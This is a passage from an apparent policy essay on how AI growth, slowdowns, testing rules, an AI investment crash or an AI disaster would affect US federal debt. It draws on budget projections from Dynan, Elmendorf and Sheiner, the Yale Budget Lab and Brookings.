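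Neglect is the more likely explanation. Elmendorf and his co-authors wrote a paper on how fiscal policy might respond to AI and were surprised to find so little earlier work on the question. If economists have produced few proposals, the tax committees have few to debate, however much time they have. Those committees are also mostly separate from the ones that handle AI testing.

Elmendorf's first choice of policy shows how long such neglect can last. He wants to revive and broaden Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade and helped them find new ones. It served 107,454 people in fiscal year 2021, and Congress let its authorisation lapse in 2022. The lapse came before the extinction warnings of 2023, so debates about AI safety cannot explain it.

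A newer bill is harder to interpret. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want companies to report layoffs caused by AI, but The Center Square reports that their bill has been stuck since November in the Senate committee for health, education, labour and pensions. The committee may have been too busy, or its chair may not have wanted the bill. Showing that attention to AI safety delayed it would take more specific evidence, such as the committee cancelling a hearing on layoffs to make room for one on catastrophic risk.

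## Would slowing or regulating AI make public debt worse?

A rule that slows AI could make the debt problem worse even if it cost the government nothing to enforce. If AI would have made the economy grow faster, slowing it would leave the country with the same debt but less income to service it. AI safety and debt reduction can therefore conflict through growth even when they draw on separate budgets, committees and staff.

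Elon Musk has high hopes for that growth. Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*, quotes him calling AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis". Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a drive to cut federal spending, in 2025, and Stan (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*, reports his view that DOGE showed the government cannot cut the deficit. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting that the only way out of debt was to grow out of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, describes a similar argument from Silicon Valley, in which AI also makes government services cheaper and perhaps lowers health spending.

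### From faster growth to less debt

The hopeful argument is that AI would let firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, which would raise incomes. The government would then collect more tax and borrow less. Its existing debt would also become a smaller share of GDP because the economy would be larger.

Musk also says AI will make goods so plentiful that prices fall. Falling prices would make the debt burden heavier, although IBTimes UK's *'1,000% Going Bankrupt'* presents them as a further way to ease it. The government owes its lenders a fixed number of dollars, so the burden depends on the size of the economy in dollars. If output grows by 5% and prices fall by 3%, the dollar value of GDP grows by only about 2%.

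How much growth helps also depends on interest rates. In the CFR podcast's figures for one year, debt is about 100% of GDP, the deficit before interest is 2.6% of GDP, and, after inflation, growth is 2% and the interest rate is 1.4%. Interest raises the debt by 1.4% while growth raises GDP by 2%, so the existing debt falls to 99.4% of GDP (100 × 1.014/1.02). New borrowing then adds 2.6 points. The table compares this with a year in which growth is roughly twice as high.

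| | Growth | Interest rate | Existing debt after a year | Debt ratio with new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 1.4% | 99.4% | 102.0% |
| Faster growth, same interest rate | 4.1% | 1.4% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Faster growth, interest rate rises equally | 4.1% | 3.5% | 99.4% | 102.0% |

Doubling growth stops the ratio from rising, but only if interest rates stay where they are. The last row overstates the problem a little, because the government pays a new rate only when it replaces an old loan. About a third of the debt falls due within a year, so faster growth would take effect a few years before the higher rates did in full.

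In the podcast *The Dangerous Economics of America's Endless Borrowing*, Justin Wolfers gives a higher estimate of the growth needed to hold the debt ratio steady: roughly 6% every year, after inflation. He assumes a deficit before interest of about 3% of GDP, and his estimate implies an interest rate of almost 3% after inflation. CBO forecasts average growth of 1.8% over the next decade. Wolfers says economists would be thrilled if AI raised growth from 2% to 3%, but with the podcast's figures the debt ratio would still rise by about one point a year.

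Few forecasters expect growth near 4%. Natasha Sarin, a co-founder of the Yale Budget Lab, told the podcast that only very optimistic technologists project such growth over a decade. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers expects it for two years. According to Sarin, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects 5% to 10%. *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers 2026) states in its subtitle that "even the optimists aren't forecasting" the growth the government needs, which is true of most economists but not of Amodei.

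All these calculations hold the deficit before interest at a fixed share of GDP. Faster growth could also shrink that deficit, and the more detailed estimates depend mostly on how much it would shrink.

### What the detailed estimates assume

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) is the most useful paper for judging a delay, because its projections cover 30 years. It starts from CBO's baseline, which already includes an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of productivity growth from AI over the coming decade. Productivity here means how much firms produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. The paper then adds further growth under four sets of assumptions, with tax and spending laws unchanged.

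| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | – | – | 175% |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Unequal gains and lost jobs | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | about 126% |
| Gains to capital and many lost jobs | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

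With shared gains, the economy is about 16% larger after 30 years and the debt ratio is 39 percentage points lower than in the baseline, but the ratio still rises from today's 101%.

Tax revenue accounts for little of the improvement. Of the 39 points, 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP, 7 from a larger GDP after subtracting higher interest on existing debt, and 30 from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so they fall behind when wages grow faster than prices. Discretionary spending would drop from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

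Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen, and warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Neither federal revenue nor yearly spending outside defence has shown a trend relative to GDP for six decades. As the country has grown richer, people have usually wanted more from the government, or lower taxes. If Congress raised spending enough to cancel all 30 points, the gain would be about 9 points.

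The other scenarios show that the effect on debt depends heavily on who earns the money. If the richest fifth of households receive all the gains, the debt ratio falls by another 10 points, because they pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. In the scenario with 2% fewer workers, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any time. The debt ratio hardly changes, but only because the paper assumes that other workers make up for the lost labour and leaves out the cost of supporting the unemployed.

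In the last scenario, productivity grows twice as much and 6% fewer people work, but debt falls no further. The extra income goes to owners of capital, and the paper estimates that they would pay only about 15% of it in tax. If they shared it with workers in the richest fifth and the government collected the usual 25.9%, the debt ratio would be 94 points below the baseline, at about 81%, which is lower than today.

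The Yale Budget Lab finds the same weakness in the tax system over a shorter period. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a scenario in which GDP grows by 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls. In that scenario, federal revenue rises by $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit of $2.2 trillion. The top federal tax rate is 37% on wages but 21% on corporate profits.

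Supporting displaced workers could use up much of the gain. In another Yale model, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* gives the resulting debt ratios for 2035:

- 118% without the surge in productivity
- 100.3% with the surge and full employment
- about 108% if many people leave the workforce and the government gives each displaced worker $5,500 a year
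- about 112% if it gives each of them about $42,000 a year.

According to the headline of Angelo (2026), AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis, "but only if Washington abandons displaced workers". This overstates the importance of payments to those workers. Debt rises to 108% even with the smaller payment, and raising the payment to $42,000 adds only 4 points more. In this model, the debt steadies because people keep their jobs.

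Brookings economists consider a larger boom. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. They then subtract five effects that an AI boom might have:

- People live longer and collect Social Security and Medicare for more years.
- Displaced workers need more income support.
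- Income shifts from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Demand for investment pushes up interest rates.
- An arms race in AI raises defence spending.

According to Pringle, these effects would together cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement, leaving a deficit of roughly 4% to 5% of GDP. That would still be a large achievement, because with debt at 110% of GDP and the economy growing by 4% a year in current prices, a deficit of 4.2% keeps the debt-to-GDP ratio steady. The offsetting effects are also far from certain. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate of GDP matters much more than any other assumption.

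At least one model gives the opposite result. A Washington Examiner column argues that higher productivity would raise interest rates and health-care costs, and that these would cost the government more than it gained in tax. The health-care argument is plausible, because nurses' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere even if AI does not make nursing faster. If the column is right, slowing AI would reduce the deficit but leave people poorer. Most estimates suggest instead that growth from AI would help the budget but probably not fix it without changes to taxes or spending.

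### What a two-year delay might cost

Dynan and colleagues do not examine AI regulation, but their figures can be used to estimate roughly what a delay would cost. In their scenario with shared gains, the economy is 5% larger after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty, so the gain in GDP grows roughly in proportion to time, and the yearly budget saving grows with it. Because debt is the sum of yearly deficits, the total reduction in debt grows roughly with the square of time.

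Suppose the whole AI boom starts two years late. After 30 years, the country has had 28 years of the boom, and the improvement in the debt ratio is 39 × (28/30)², or about 34 points instead of 39. The ratio ends at 141% of GDP instead of 136%.

The effect of a delay depends on how much the AI boom would lower the debt ratio. If the boom would lower it by 94 points, a two-year delay would leave the ratio about 12 points higher than without the delay. If Congress would have spent most of the gain, leaving a reduction of only 9 points, the delay would add about 1 point. The square rule is least reliable over short periods, because it assumes a smooth boom and leaves out any effect of the delay itself on financial markets.

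Congress could offset a loss of 5 points by reducing the deficit by about 0.17% of GDP a year over the 30 years, ignoring interest, or a little over $50 billion a year at the economy's current size. Stopping the debt ratio from rising already requires deficit cuts of roughly 2% of GDP a year, so the delay would increase the required cuts by about a twelfth. How the government taxes AI profits could matter far more, making a difference of 45 points in the scenario with the fastest growth.

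The budget would bear only a small part of the cost of a delay. If AI adds about half a percent to GDP each year, a two-year delay would leave the economy about 1% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. That is roughly $900 per person a year, or $25,000 over 28 years without discounting. At $10 million per life, the delay would make up for this loss if it lowered everyone's chance of dying by a quarter of a percentage point, for example from 5% to 4.75%. If AI would also have brought life-saving medical advances, as the Brookings economists expect, the delay would have to lower the risk by more.

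Someone who thinks AI risk is negligible will therefore see a delay as a serious mistake, with the extra debt among the smaller reasons. But the delay will seem well worth it to anyone who thinks two years of preparation would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

### Slowdowns and testing rules

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. These proposals would have very different effects on the debt. Outside evaluators need not delay a company's work at all, but companies that agree to develop AI more slowly also postpone some of the growth. If growth reached the 5% to 10% that Amodei forecasts, a two-year delay would cost much more than 5 points of GDP.

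An agreement between countries to slow AI could also save money. Part of what Harris and colleagues subtract from the improvement is spending on an AI arms race. If rival governments slowed down together and could check on each other, each might spend less on defence. A country that slowed down alone might instead spend more to protect itself from the others.

How much a testing rule adds to public debt depends on whether developers can keep working while they wait. Suppose regulators hold back every new system for three months, but its developer can train the next one in the meantime. Each system then arrives three months late, and by the same square rule the debt ratio is about 0.6 points higher after 30 years. If the developer has to wait for the results before starting the next system, the delays accumulate. A company that would have finished a new system every 12 months now takes 15,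 so it progresses a fifth more slowly. If AI's contribution to growth also falls by a fifth, the debt ratio ends about 8 points higher, a larger increase than a single two-year delay would cause.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of rules that cover only the most advanced systems. Most of the growth has to come from ordinary firms that learn to use AI, and new technologies can take years to show up in productivity statistics, as Platypus Economics points out. A hospital still learning to use last year's system loses little if next year's arrives three months late. Rules on how hospitals use AI could cost the budget more, because the federal government spends over $1.1 trillion a year on Medicare and Medicaid and some of the largest potential savings are in health care.

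Safety rules might also help growth by making people more willing to accept AI. Dynan and colleagues note that public resistance could keep AI's economic effects small, and cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. If testing prevented a serious accident, people might accept AI in more schools, banks and clinics. But nobody has measured this effect, and a rule that makes an unreliable product look safe could reduce trust when the product fails.

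High debt could in turn affect AI policy. A government that counts on growth from AI to steady its finances has a reason to resist any rule that might slow that growth. Cutting the deficit by other means would weaken that reason, and so might make AI safety rules easier to pass.

### How a crash or disaster would affect the debt

AI could also damage the public finances without making anyone richer. The economist Dean Baker estimates that AI investment is about 1.6% of US GDP, most of it in computing equipment and software. In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026), he expects this investment to fall almost to zero if investors decide that AI companies are worth much less than they thought. People whose shares lost value would also spend less. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, calculates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion,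 or 0.65% of GDP.

If both happened within a year and nothing replaced the lost spending, GDP would end up about 2.25% lower than expected. The drop would be smaller if many of the missing chips would have been imported. The smaller GDP alone would raise the debt ratio from 100% to about 102.3%. The government would also lose roughly 0.4% of GDP in tax, because it collects about 17.5% of GDP in revenue. Together, these would raise the debt ratio by nearly 3 points in one year, before any spending on unemployment benefits or a rescue. Bivens doubts that the fall in consumer spending alone would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, but the economy may already be weak when it happens.

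An abrupt ban on new AI systems could itself set off a crash if investors sold and companies cancelled data centres, so anyone who wants a slowdown has a reason to announce it early and phase it in. But a serious AI accident could frighten investors just as badly and lead to a hurried ban. Testing that prevented such an accident would therefore protect public finances as well as people.

A two-year delay would have to reduce risk a lot to be justified on budget grounds alone. If an AI disaster that most people survived would add 25 points to the debt ratio, a delay that adds 5 points would have to make that disaster 20 percentage points less likely to offset its own cost. The case for a delay therefore rests mainly on the lives it might save. A testing rule that adds 0.6 points would need to lower the chance of such a disaster by only about 2.4 percentage points.

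Lower debt would help the government respond to any AI harms that safety work failed to prevent. Just before the 2008 financial crisis, federal debt was about 35% of GDP. It rose during the recession that followed and jumped again during Covid. Wolfers, in *How I learned to stop relaxing and start worrying about the debt*, still thinks the people who opposed borrowing in 2009 were wrong, because the government had plenty of room to borrow and a slow recovery did lasting harm. He worries about debt now because a government that wants to act boldly in an emergency has to make room to borrow in ordinary times.

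Fiscal space works like insurance. The premium is higher taxes or lower spending now, and the payout is the ability to borrow later at a reasonable interest rate. If an emergency added 25 points to the debt ratio, a country that began at 35% would end at 60%, while the United States would end at about 125%. Lenders might accept that level, as they have accepted each previous increase, but Wolfers says he is no longer confident that there won't be a fiscal crisis.

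The same fiscal space would also help in a war or a pandemic, so its value does not depend on any particular estimate of AI risk. But a recession could make lenders nervous before AI has added much to growth, as Christian Keller of Barclays warns in *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* (Bahceli, 2026). A government that had put off cutting its deficit because it expected an AI boom would then have to borrow more just when lenders had become nervous.

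### Does debt matter if AI brings riches or ruin?

Some people take the possibility of extreme outcomes as a reason to stop worrying about debt. They reason that the country could easily afford its debt if AI made it very rich, and that nobody would be left to pay if AI killed everyone. Baker makes a similar argument about two less extreme cases. He writes that people shouldn't worry about the debt whether AI is a bubble about to collapse or is about to transform the economy.

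Baker considers two cases: AI is a bubble about to collapse, or it is about to transform the economy. This leaves out many possibilities in between. For example, AI might be a useful technology that adds a few tenths of a percentage point to growth each year. The argument about riches and ruin also omits these possibilities.

| Future | What happens to the debt | Would lower debt today help? |
|---|---|---|
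| Ruin: AI kills everyone | Nobody is left to pay it or to collect it | Only in the years before the catastrophe |
| Riches: AI multiplies growth | The ratio falls if the government can tax the gains and interest rates rise less than growth | Somewhat, especially if the gains go to lightly taxed capital |
| In between: modest growth, a crash, or a disaster that most people survive | The ratio probably keeps rising | Yes |

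Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of bringing ruin and a 30% chance of bringing riches, and that lower debt would be worthless in either case. Lower debt would keep its full value in the remaining 60% of cases, so a deficit deal otherwise worth $1 trillion would be worth $600 billion to this person. That is a reason to want a somewhat smaller deal, but not to ignore the debt. To dismiss the debt altogether, they would have to be almost certain of an extreme outcome and expect it soon.

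Faster growth would not automatically solve the debt problem either. If the economy grew by 10% a year while the interest rate stayed at 1.4%, the debt ratio in the worked example would fall from 100% to about 95% in a year. If the interest rate rose by as much as growth and applied to all the debt, the ratio would rise to about 102%, just as it does now. The government would then have to collect more tax relative to GDP or let its spending grow more slowly than GDP, which is what most of the improvement in the 30-year projections depends on. A column in the Oman Observer calls it hyperbole to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, to solve all of rich countries' problems, because it would shift income from workers to owners of capital.

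Interest rates might rise before either extreme arrives. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that the prospect of riches and the prospect of ruin both push them up. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who think they may be dead by then. With less saving, borrowers have to offer lenders more. A standard formula expresses the idea:

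interest rate after inflation = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here impatience is how much people prefer having something now rather than later, and θ is risk aversion, as in Martin and Pindyck's model. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 4% raises the interest rate by two percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one point. With debt at 100% of GDP, each extra point eventually costs the government about 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $320 billion.

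If this is right, debt would matter more in the years before the outcome, contrary to the argument that it hardly matters. Expecting riches or ruin would make debt more expensive to carry, especially for a government that had borrowed heavily. This would happen only if investors believed that one of these futures was likely and near. Some people might also save more in case AI takes their job, and foreign investors attracted by an American boom could hold interest rates down. Treasury yields are already more than a percentage point above CBO's projection, but this is weak evidence that lenders expect transformative AI, because they may be worried about inflation or the debt itself.

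The argument also conflicts with another objection to slowing AI. Someone who believes debt will not matter, because AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone, cannot consistently oppose a two-year delay on the grounds that it would add 5 points to the debt ratio.
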